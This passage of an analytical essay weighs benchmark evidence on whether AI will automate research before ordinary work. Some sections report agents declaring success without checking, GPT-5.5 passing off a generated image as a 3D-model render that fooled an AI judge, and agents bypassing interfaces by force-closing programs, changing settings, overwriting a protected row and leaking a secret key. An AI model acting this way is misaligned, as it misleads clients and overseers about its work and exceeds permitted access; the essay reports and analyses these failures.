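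By that standard, 99.9% is a fair measure of what Astra can do as people use it, since an employee doesn't have to forget their reasoning after every keystroke. The 62.7% still shows that Astra does much worse when it must decide for itself what to write down, a skill it would need on any project too long for its memory. The agents in the shadow evaluations of research papers had a similar weakness, losing track of their instructions after a few days.

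Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that Claude Opus 5 also reached a nearly perfect score with the company's open-source harness, while it scored 30.2% in the official test. Outside developers don't have access to the unreleased games, so the company presumably used the public ones, which seem to be easier. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the unreleased ones, using the same harness for both.

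### General learning or practice for the test

A company could train a model for ARC-AGI much as Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof for the olympiad, using puzzles the model generates instead of formal mathematics problems. After millions of these puzzles, few of the benchmark's tasks would be truly unfamiliar, even if the model had never seen any of them.

The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not the companies intended it. Its evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received the puzzles as grids of numbers and named the correct colour for each number, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor ARC-AGI. This shows that the model had learned about the benchmark during training, but Google may not have trained it on the benchmark deliberately, because ARC-AGI tasks are widely available online.

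The foundation's 2025 competition gives another reason for caution. The winning team scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 with a model of only 4 billion parameters (adjustable connections), after training it on artificial puzzles. A model that small is far from generally competent, so targeted practice can raise scores on static puzzles by a fair amount.

The same kind of practice is possible for ARC-AGI-3, since each game is a program that reports when the player has finished a level. The designers tried to make such practice less useful by making the games different from one another. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. The 55 games in the official test are also unreleased, although they pass through the AI companies' servers when ARC Prize runs the models.

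Astra's efficiency is the most striking evidence of general learning. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. In its notes, it invented a compact shorthand for each game's objects and rules. When ARC Prize let it write code while playing tu93, its work looked much more like building a theory than recalling an answer. It wrote one program to find a way through the maze, then others for combat and patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened.

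But efficiency can also come from practice. ARC Prize did not choose its testers for their experience with puzzles, so if Astra had trained on thousands of artificial games, it would be an experienced player compared with beginners. Agno's *ARC-AGI Arcade* shows how much prior knowledge can help. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.33% on public games by itself and 96.42% after reading notes GPT-5.6 made while playing. So a fairly small model can play well once it knows the rules, and most of the difficulty is in discovering them.

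Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a stronger criticism, that Astra's record scores rely on heavy prompt optimisation. ARC Prize's description of the tests doesn't support this for ARC-AGI-3, because the adapter only changes how the model keeps its history. A more plausible worry is that the companies trained their models for this kind of game, which outsiders can't rule out without knowing what data the companies trained on.

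### Commercial video games

Games that nobody designed as a test for AI provide a partial check. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen. But the game came out in 2004 and many guides to it are online, so the model did not have to discover much.

A better example is Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after GPT-5.6 Sol's training data ended. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, showed the model winning one of the game's randomised daily challenges. The model could not have memorised the challenge, but it could have read a lot about the first Slay the Spire, and the cards' effects are printed on them. One win is also too few to estimate a success rate. Still, the model scored only 7.8% in the official ARC-AGI-3 test that month, so that score was a poor guide to how it would handle a new game with normal memory.

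### Is failure on novelty still a fair summary?

In March 2026, AI was solving research-level mathematics but could barely finish the first level of a simple game, which could be cited as evidence for the science-first path. That argument is now much weaker, because the strongest models discover the rules of unfamiliar games at least as efficiently as ordinary people do, while people still set the research agenda at AI companies. The generality-first path predicts this combination. The science-first path also allows it, since on that path AI can remain weak at such puzzles but doesn't have to.

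The result is weak evidence of how well AI handles novelty outside games. ARC Prize stresses that its environments have fixed rules and definite goals, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. A player can try an action with almost no effort or risk, the action always has the same effect in the same situation, and finishing a level confirms that the player's theory was good enough. A new employee at a disorganised company has none of these advantages, and neither does a biologist. But finding a hidden rule by choosing informative actions is close to what experimenters do, so progress on ARC-AGI-3 may reflect skills that help with research as much as skills that help with ordinary work.

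The first scores on the next unfamiliar format should be more informative than further gains on this one. GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered ARC-AGI-2 but scored 7.8% when it had to act instead of studying finished examples, and poor memory explains only part of that drop. If models have since become better at learning in general, they should do well on a new kind of test from the start. If they start near zero again and catch up within months, training for each new format would better explain the gains. ARC Prize is considering testing open-ended innovation in its next benchmarks, which would bring them closer to research.

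## Everyday computer work and paid jobs

Much everyday work is easy to describe but full of details to get right, and it can take a long time to show whether it succeeded. Someone who files an expense claim may not find out for days that a receipt was missing, whereas a player of an ARC-AGI-3 game knows when a level is finished. On the science-first path, AI would still be poor at such work when it was close to automating most research.

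### Long tasks on an ordinary desktop

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, tests agents on 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The agent sees screenshots and can click, type or run commands. It works with spreadsheets, email, video editors and imitation websites for banking and travel. Some tasks change midway when a new message arrives, and some require the agent to ask a simulated user for missing information.

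The scoring program checks the final state of the computer against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result, fully completing 20.6% of the tasks. With partial credit it scored 54.8%. On the original OSWorld, where a typical task takes a person about two minutes, the same model scored 83.5%.

OpenAI later reported 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. That figure includes partial credit, so it is most comparable with the 54.8% score, not the 20.6%. A partial score also doesn't show how many tasks an agent finished. An agent that met 20 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would score 74% without completing any. In the June results, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had almost identical partial scores (49.5% and 48.9%), but GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of the tasks and Opus 4.7 completed 18.2%.

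Test conditions can also differ. The original test used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to play the user and to judge results that a program can't check. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) used a Qwen model for both. A more forthcoming simulated user or a more lenient judge could raise the score even if the agent stayed the same.

### An expense claim that went wrong

In one task, the agent has to claim travel expenses through an old-fashioned web portal. The form needs personal details that appear only in an earlier claim, a new email arrives while the agent is working, and one inconsistency in the evidence calls for a question to the user. A careful person would find this tedious but not especially difficult. *OSWorld 2.0* describes how Claude Opus 4.7 failed:

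1. The agent read the company's guide and found the rules for account codes.
2. It collected evidence from several applications and compared the expenses with the bank charges.
3. As it carried this information from one application to another, it lost some of the exact details, including the daily allowance and which documents to attach.
4. It submitted the claim without checking the finished form properly against the evidence.

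The agent understood the task and did most of the work, but an accounts department would have had to send the claim back. A person would probably have written down facts like the daily allowance, but agents often keep them only in their running reasoning, where they can be lost over hundreds of steps.

In a purchasing task with similar traps, chat messages changed the budget and the permitted suppliers while the agent was working. Opus 4.7 missed a colleague's approval of one purchase. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file instead of using the spreadsheet program, and overwrote a protected row.

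The table shows how often some of these problems occurred in each model's 108 runs. A run can have several problems.

| Problem | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Final result plausible but not exactly right | 85% | 84% |
| Stopped or declared success before finishing or checking the work | 83% | 80% |
| Lost track of the instructions or the plan | 48% | 54% |
| Misread or missed something on the screen | 20% | 46% |
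| Ran short of steps or time | 1% | 24% |
| Possible fault in the test environment or scoring | 43% | 40% |

GPT-5.5 assigned these labels, including those for its own runs, and people then checked them, so small differences between the two models mean little. But GPT-5.5 almost never ran short of steps, and it usually stopped while it could still have found and corrected its mistakes. All the models the team examined spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from and repairing errors.

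### Why easy tasks can be hard

Long tasks require very high reliability at each step. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a task has 100 independent steps that all have to be right, its chance of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%.

When Opus 4.8 took one action at a time, it used about 190 steps per task and completed 18.5% of the tasks. On the same simple assumptions, that implies 99.1% reliability per step. To complete 90% of the tasks, it would need about 99.94%, or one-sixteenth as many mistakes per step.

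Real steps aren't independent, and many mistakes are harmless or easy to undo. People make mistakes too, but they notice many in time to fix them. If the agent that is 99% reliable at each step caught and repaired half its mistakes, its chance of finishing the 100-step task would rise from 37% to 61%. Better checking could help a lot even if the agent became no better at individual steps.

Agents can also find the right button on a screen but fail to click it. In one task, a pop-up advertisement keeps moving around the screen on a travel site. The agent finds the close button in its screenshot, but the button has moved by the time it clicks. A person would follow the button with the mouse and hardly notice the problem. Even on a still screen, an agent can click slightly to the side of the right button, as *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) notes of an early smartphone agent.

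People also rely on context that isn't in the request. An employee knows that last month's claim contains their staff number and that a manager's latest message overrides an earlier one. Agents in *OSWorld 2.0* did worst on tasks that required them to find unstated information, keep track of many items or choose between conflicting sources.

Of the tasks that take a skilled person less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents and 44% were hard. Judging by the percentages, this group contained only nine tasks, and the results average strong models with much weaker ones, so the exact shares are not reliable. Still, the time a task takes a person seems to predict AI success less well here than in software.

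### Freelance projects that clients paid for

The Remote Labor Index, introduced in October 2025, tests AI on complete freelance projects (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). Its 240 projects come from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

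Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's. A project counts as automated if a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least equally good. At launch, the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects. Scale Labs found that about 46% of the failures involved amateurish work and 36% incomplete work, such as a video that ended too soon.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that on 9 November Anthropic published a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The best score has therefore doubled about every three months, but it can't keep doing so for much longer, because little more than one further doubling would take it to 100%.

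More generous test conditions explain some of the early rise. The original tests allowed $30 of computing per project. In July, the Center for AI Safety allowed $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. It also gave agents up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications, and added a second agent to criticise the first one's work as a demanding client would. Nobody has measured how much each change contributed. Opus 4.8 had the same kind of help in July but scored only 8.3%, so the choice of model clearly matters.

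The July results also included a false success. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but made it with an image generator instead of from the 3D model, which was misshapen and had no surface textures. A client who looked only at the picture might have accepted it.

An AI judge was easily fooled in the same way, estimating that GPT-5.5 had automated 17.9% of the projects when human evaluators accepted only 6.3%. The Center for AI Safety points out that detecting the fake requires opening and inspecting the 3D file, so the judge needs the same software skills that the worker lacks. AI reviewers of research papers have a similar problem when they read the text without running the code.

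Projects that took freelancers longer were no harder for the agents. Current models can finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but they still can't transcribe music to a professional standard, which a skilled person can do quickly. METR's time horizons therefore can't predict when AI will be able to do this kind of work.

### From a project to a job

The 41.3% covers only self-contained projects, so it is not the share of remote jobs that AI could do. The index also leaves out work that requires client contact, such as tutoring, and work whose success becomes clear only after months, such as improving a website's search ranking. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on such tests to go with real usefulness, but they argue that even high scores would not show that AI could do a whole digital job. An employee also has to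 notice what needs doing, much as a researcher has to find a question.

How well AI systems perform depends heavily on how much instruction they get. OpenAI's GDPval compares AI systems with professionals in 44 occupations, and Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* reports that human raters preferred Claude Opus 4.1's work to the professional's in 47% of cases. The best agent on the Remote Labor Index, also in 2025, scored 2.5%. Part of the gap exists because the index's projects involve more complicated files. But GDPval also gives detailed specifications, while many of the freelancers' clients left out requirements. Someone who writes a complete specification has already done some of the work, as the scientists did when they told research agents what a successful paper had to contain.

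In *KOLAB* (Hayati, Setiani and colleagues, 2026), 50 professionals worked on problems from their own jobs with Claude and other AI tools. They used 66% of the outputs unchanged, modified 19% and rejected 15%. AI is evidently useful across many occupations, including architecture and music production, but the participants chose what to delegate, so the figures don't measure how much of their jobs AI could do alone.

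Hayati and colleagues also asked models to predict what each professional would do with an output. The models did this poorly and tended to overestimate how satisfied the professionals were. An agent that can't predict when its work will be rejected can't reliably decide when to stop and ask or when to try again. Research agents made a similar mistake when they submitted papers without enough evidence.

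### Weaknesses that research and office work share

Agents doing office work lose track of instructions, stop early and approve their own faulty results, just as the agents that wrote research papers did. This makes it more likely that the same fixes would improve both kinds of work.

Ordinary work may benefit more from criticism than research does. The Center for AI Safety found that the critic agent improved freelance projects, because workers tended to be too optimistic about what they had made. Criticism helped much less in the shadow evaluations of research papers, where the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A missing attachment or a badly shaped ring has an obvious fix once someone points it out, but a failed research idea may need a better one to replace it, which criticism alone doesn't supply. On this evidence, better checking could let AI do a lot of office work while research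 still depended on people for new ideas.

But some weaknesses in everyday computer work matter less for AI research, which is largely text and code. An agent could do most of it without being able to edit a video or follow a moving button. If visual work were the last obstacle to general competence, AI research could well be automated first. This argument applies less to biology or chemistry, where researchers must often interpret images and work out what went wrong with physical equipment.

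### Failures of access

Some failures on everyday tasks reflect how the agent connects to the computer. The moving pop-up is hard to close partly because the agent works from separate screenshots and can't watch the screen while it decides where to click. Letting Opus 4.7 take several actions at a time raised its completion rate from 13.9% to 18.2%, although that is only about five more tasks. In about 40% of the runs in the table, the environment or the scoring may have contributed to the failure.

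If a company connected its expense-claims agent directly to the bank records and the claims database, the agent would have no screens to misread. It would still have to remember the daily allowance, notice the new email and check the form, so better access would remove only some causes of failure.

Direct access also creates risks, because agents often take shortcuts when something blocks them. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 bypassed the visible interface in 27 of its 108 runs and Opus 4.7 did so in 45, for example by forcibly closing programs or changing system settings. One agent uploaded a software project and appeared to have completed the task, but it included a secret access key in the files, which would give an employer good reason to stop using it.

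AI models are similarly middling at working with business software. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9%, Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% and GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

AI's progress on written work appears to be broad. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers evaluate AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based job tasks, collecting more than 60,000 evaluations. They found that AI improved gradually across most tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps confined to narrow groups of them. They included only tasks that a language model could plausibly help with, so the result doesn't cover video editing or computer-aided design. But if AI keeps improving this evenly at written work, it could automate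 most research while much ordinary office work was still beyond it only if developers made unusually fast progress on research judgement.

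## Three readings of the record

Forecasters can agree on nearly all of these results and still disagree about whether AI will automate research before other work. Some expect AI companies to automate their own research first and everything else afterwards. Others think agents still lack abilities that any demanding job requires, so they expect research to be among the last jobs AI takes over. A third group expects AI to automate work that is easy to check before work that isn't.

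### Research first, starting with AI research

The AI Futures Project expects AI to take over AI research well before it reaches general ability. Clark and Anthropic argue that current methods could be enough to automate that research. Clark thinks AI may not need radical new ideas to automate its own development, because people mostly improve it by scaling up a system that works, seeing what breaks, fixing it and scaling it up again. Anthropic adds that ideas as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. An agent that could run this whole cycle would have plenty of work to do between those ideas.

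Anthropic's argument has a cautious version and a bolder one. In the cautious version, Claude never develops good research taste, so people spend their time on the few per cent of the work that sets the direction and Claude does the rest. Each researcher then steers far more work than before. In the bolder version, models lack taste for a while and then acquire it, as they have other skills. Only the bolder version leads to research automation, because in the cautious one people still choose the direction.

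Anthropic has some evidence for the bolder version. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had made a mistake. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the answer with the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Because Anthropic chose moments when researchers had made mistakes, these figures don't show that Claude has better judgement than they do. The improvement between models is stronger evidence, although a Claude judge may simply favor the way newer Claude models write.

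In another study, Claude agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

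The shadow evaluations of research papers fit this view worst, because the agents failed at AI research itself, where AI should succeed first. The best reply is that an AI company rarely needs its agents to write a publishable paper. It needs cheaper training and higher scores. Agents are already good at achieving both, so they could speed up AI research a great deal, but someone still has to set the target. Naam points out in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that Anthropic's own chart shows AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of its research tasks and completing none of them autonomously.

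Clark and Anthropic argue that AI research will be automated soon. This supports the science-first path only if most other work takes longer to automate, and neither claims that it will. Clark says the same evidence points to AI systems that can run businesses on their own, and Anthropic expects companies of 100 people to do the work of 1,000.

### Can the speed-up sustain itself?

A feedback loop could open such a gap. If better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, research ability might pull ahead while ordinary skills improve at their usual pace. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examine when this would happen. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps getting faster without any growth in outside inputs, such as human staff and training compute.

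Even a company that automated all its AI research could slow down, because improvements may become harder to find as the easy ones run out. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* measures this effect with the "returns to R&D". If doubling the number of researchers doubles the efficiency of the software, the returns are 1. If it quadruples the efficiency, they are 2. When AI does the research, returns above 1 make software progress self-reinforcing.

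People still do much of the research, so Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities and ask whether the product exceeds 1:

return to research × gain in research effort per unit of AI capability × gain in capability from better algorithms

They set the first at 1, because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They set the third at 6.5, meaning the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 6.5 points when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. The second must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive.

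The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI did not clearly make engineers more productive. Anthropic's researchers later estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, or 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold estimate too high, so they conclude that AI progress is probably not yet accelerating by itself, though the feedback is getting stronger.

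This conclusion depends heavily on whether the calculation uses the productivity of individual staff or of the whole company. At the threshold of 15% per point, productivity doubles about every five points. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported twice the speed-up from their best internal model as from Mythos 5. If the two models are less than five points apart, those answers, taken literally, would put Anthropic over the threshold. But METR's central figures imply that AI made the whole company only about 1.8 times as fast. Using 1.8 instead of 4 gives less than 4% per point, far below the threshold. The company-wide figure fits the formula better, because the formula covers all research effort, not just the hours people spend at their desks.

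Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. The 9% estimate implies that it would have to be less than twice as strong, and the company-wide figure implies about four times. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that runaway growth is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest, and that much depends on how long each cycle of the loop takes.

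A shortage of computing power could also stop the loop. Epoch AI notes that researchers and experiments may be poor substitutes for each other, like labour and machinery in US manufacturing, for which economists have estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.7. At that value, if both inputs were equally important at the start, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers could raise research output only about fivefold without more computing power. Nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research.

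Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five AI researchers to imagine 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They gave a similar range, guessing that 900 times as much thinking would make progress only 2 to 20 times as fast, mainly because experiments would still take time and computing power.

If computing power limits progress, companies have to buy more of it, and selling AI that does ordinary work is one way to raise the money. Automated AI research and general competence would then tend to advance together. If the loop of AI improving AI could instead run for years on existing chips, the science-first path would be much more likely, at least for AI research.

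### Research late, because judgement is part of general competence

Epoch AI's essay, which *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?* attributes to Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, gives an economic reason to expect AI to automate ordinary work before research. Erdil and Barnett estimate that research and development accounted for only about 20% of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988. The country also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. A company looking for revenue should therefore train its models for ordinary jobs.

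This is a good argument about where AI will earn money, but a weaker one about which abilities will come first, because a less valuable skill can be easier to train. AI companies also have a special reason to automate their own research, since they hope it will improve everything else they sell.

Erdil and Barnett's other argument, that research needs many of the same abilities as ordinary jobs, has more support in the record. Agents in the shadow evaluations misjudged their evidence and kept following dead ends, and one reviewer thought the results were "clearly a result of post hoc choices", according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. Agents doing office work also approved their own faulty results.

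Naam stresses how many tasks an autonomous researcher would have to complete in sequence. At OpenAI, models working without human help completed 86% of research tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. If a project required ten such tasks in a row, and failures were independent and nobody repaired them, the chance of completing all ten would be 22%.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the hardest result to explain on this view. Claude suggested a method that Alpöge expects to astonish other mathematicians, in the same year that Claude models submitted faulty expense claims. If good judgement were a single ability that arrived only with general competence, Claude models should have been able to file expense claims correctly before they could contribute to such a proof.

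The best reply is that Claude could propose many bad ideas as long as the final proof passed Lean's check, and that Alpöge had already chosen the problem and part of the approach. This is persuasive, but anyone who argues it concedes that AI's ability in some kinds of research can far exceed its general competence. Naam accepts this himself. He expects "narrow superintelligence" in formal mathematics and parts of computer science, where machines can generate and grade their own training problems without waiting for people or the physical world.

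### The cheap-checking explanation

If how soon AI can automate work depends on how easily results can be checked, it would automate some kinds of research earlier than others. Mathematics and the checkable parts of AI research would come first, along with any ordinary work that a program can check. Most experimental science would be automated when AI reaches general competence, or later. This would explain why the same models can prove theorems but fail to recognise when a line of research isn't working.

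The same division exists within AI research. Lermen (2026) argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that work on making models more capable is easier to automate than alignment research, which tries to make them behave as intended. An agent can measure whether its change improved a coding score, but defining and measuring whether a model is free of deception is much harder.

A rising score can mislead. *AI Safety Isn’t So Unique* argues that the important question in machine learning is "which line went up", rather than whether one did. A researcher can choose a benchmark that makes a method look good, or tune the method so closely to one dataset that it fails elsewhere. The real test is whether other people build on the work, but developers can't wait years for that before each round of training. They have to use quicker measures, which a model may learn to exploit. By this argument,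 companies could automate raising scores long before they automated most AI research.

Cunningham and colleagues show how progress on the checkable parts might then stall. Suppose training a model takes two steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient cuts the total computing power to 55% of what it was, so training becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. Even if the step needed no computing power, training would only become twice as efficient. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a finished model run faster, and less in designing new kinds of network. Progress could therefore speed up for a while, then slow once the easy parts are done.

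Freelance work fits this explanation worst. Only people could reliably judge the projects in the Remote Labor Index, yet the share that the best agent completed acceptably rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. On this explanation, agents should have improved more slowly at work that takes so much effort to check.

A defender can reply that the agents learned to write code and use software on tasks that were easy to check, and that these skills carried over to the freelance projects. More generous test conditions also helped. That is probably right, but if skills carry over this well, they should help with research judgement too, and the difference between checkable and uncheckable work would then matter less each year.

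The explanation also risks being untestable. A program can check most of each office task in *OSWorld 2.0*, but the best model in June fully completed only about a fifth of the tasks. If supporters of the explanation can attribute any failure on checkable work to training that hasn't happened yet, and any success on uncheckable work to skills carrying over, no result could count against it. They need to say in advance how far they expect skills to carry over.

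### Counting one cause twice

Easy checking also affects how strongly the evidence can support either path. One way to weigh a finding is by its likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing it on the science-first path divided by the chance on the generality-first path. A ratio above 1 favours the science-first path, and one below 1 favours the generality-first path. If the findings are independent, multiplying their ratios gives their combined weight.

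The following numbers are invented. Suppose that AI's success in mathematics has a ratio of 2, its poor judgement of evidence has a ratio of 0.5, and its mastery of unfamiliar games has a ratio of 0.8:

2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8

Someone who began by thinking the two orderings equally likely would now give the science-first path a probability of 0.8/1.8, or about 44%.

Now suppose the same person counts olympiad exams and open problems as two findings, each with a ratio of 2:

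2 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.6

The probability rises to about 62%, which seems to favour the opposite ordering. But a model trained on mathematics whose answers are easy to check is likely to do well at both exams and open problems. Once the exam results are known, success on open problems should change the odds only by the amount that easy checking doesn't already explain. In this example, that extra evidence would need a likelihood ratio above 1.25 to make the science-first path the more likely one.

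Even a ratio of 2 is generous, since both orderings predict early success on checkable research. Double counting can also favour the generality-first path. AI systems may stop early in research projects and office tasks for the same reason, in which case counting the two failures separately would overstate the case for that path.

### Three distortions

Researchers mostly build tests whose answers they can mark, so the record contains far more scores for coding and mathematics than for choosing research questions. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled covered only well-specified tasks. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, suggests that human researchers often specify the tasks, following goals set by managers. The shortage of tests for choosing questions makes AI look closer to automating research than it is. The record may overstate AI's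 ability at ordinary work just as much, because few tests cover whole jobs.

Outsiders also can't access the companies' strongest models. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda. The limit to disclosed systems matters because they also found that companies don't systematically report how much of their research AI does or how many improvements come from its ideas.

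When labs announce research results from unreleased models, AI's lead in research over ordinary work can look larger than it is. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from an internal model stronger than GPT-6 Astra, while independent tests of office work mostly use models that anyone can buy. Comparing these results doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the tasks and how much from the models. The internal model might also be much better than public models at office tasks such as expense claims, but OpenAI has less reason to announce that.

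Studies also lag behind the models. Forethought interviewed its five researchers in March 2024 and published their answers a year later. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a six-month-old result describes a model with about a third of the current horizon. A program can score an exam on the day a model comes out, but people may need months to set up and grade a research project. The evidence on judgement therefore tends to be older than the evidence on checkable skills. This makes judgement look further behind than it is and favours the generality-first path.

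The estimate of 9% per point has the same problem. Cunningham and colleagues published it in September 2026, but it relies on a fourfold gain from a March survey. They cite OpenAI's July statement that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.
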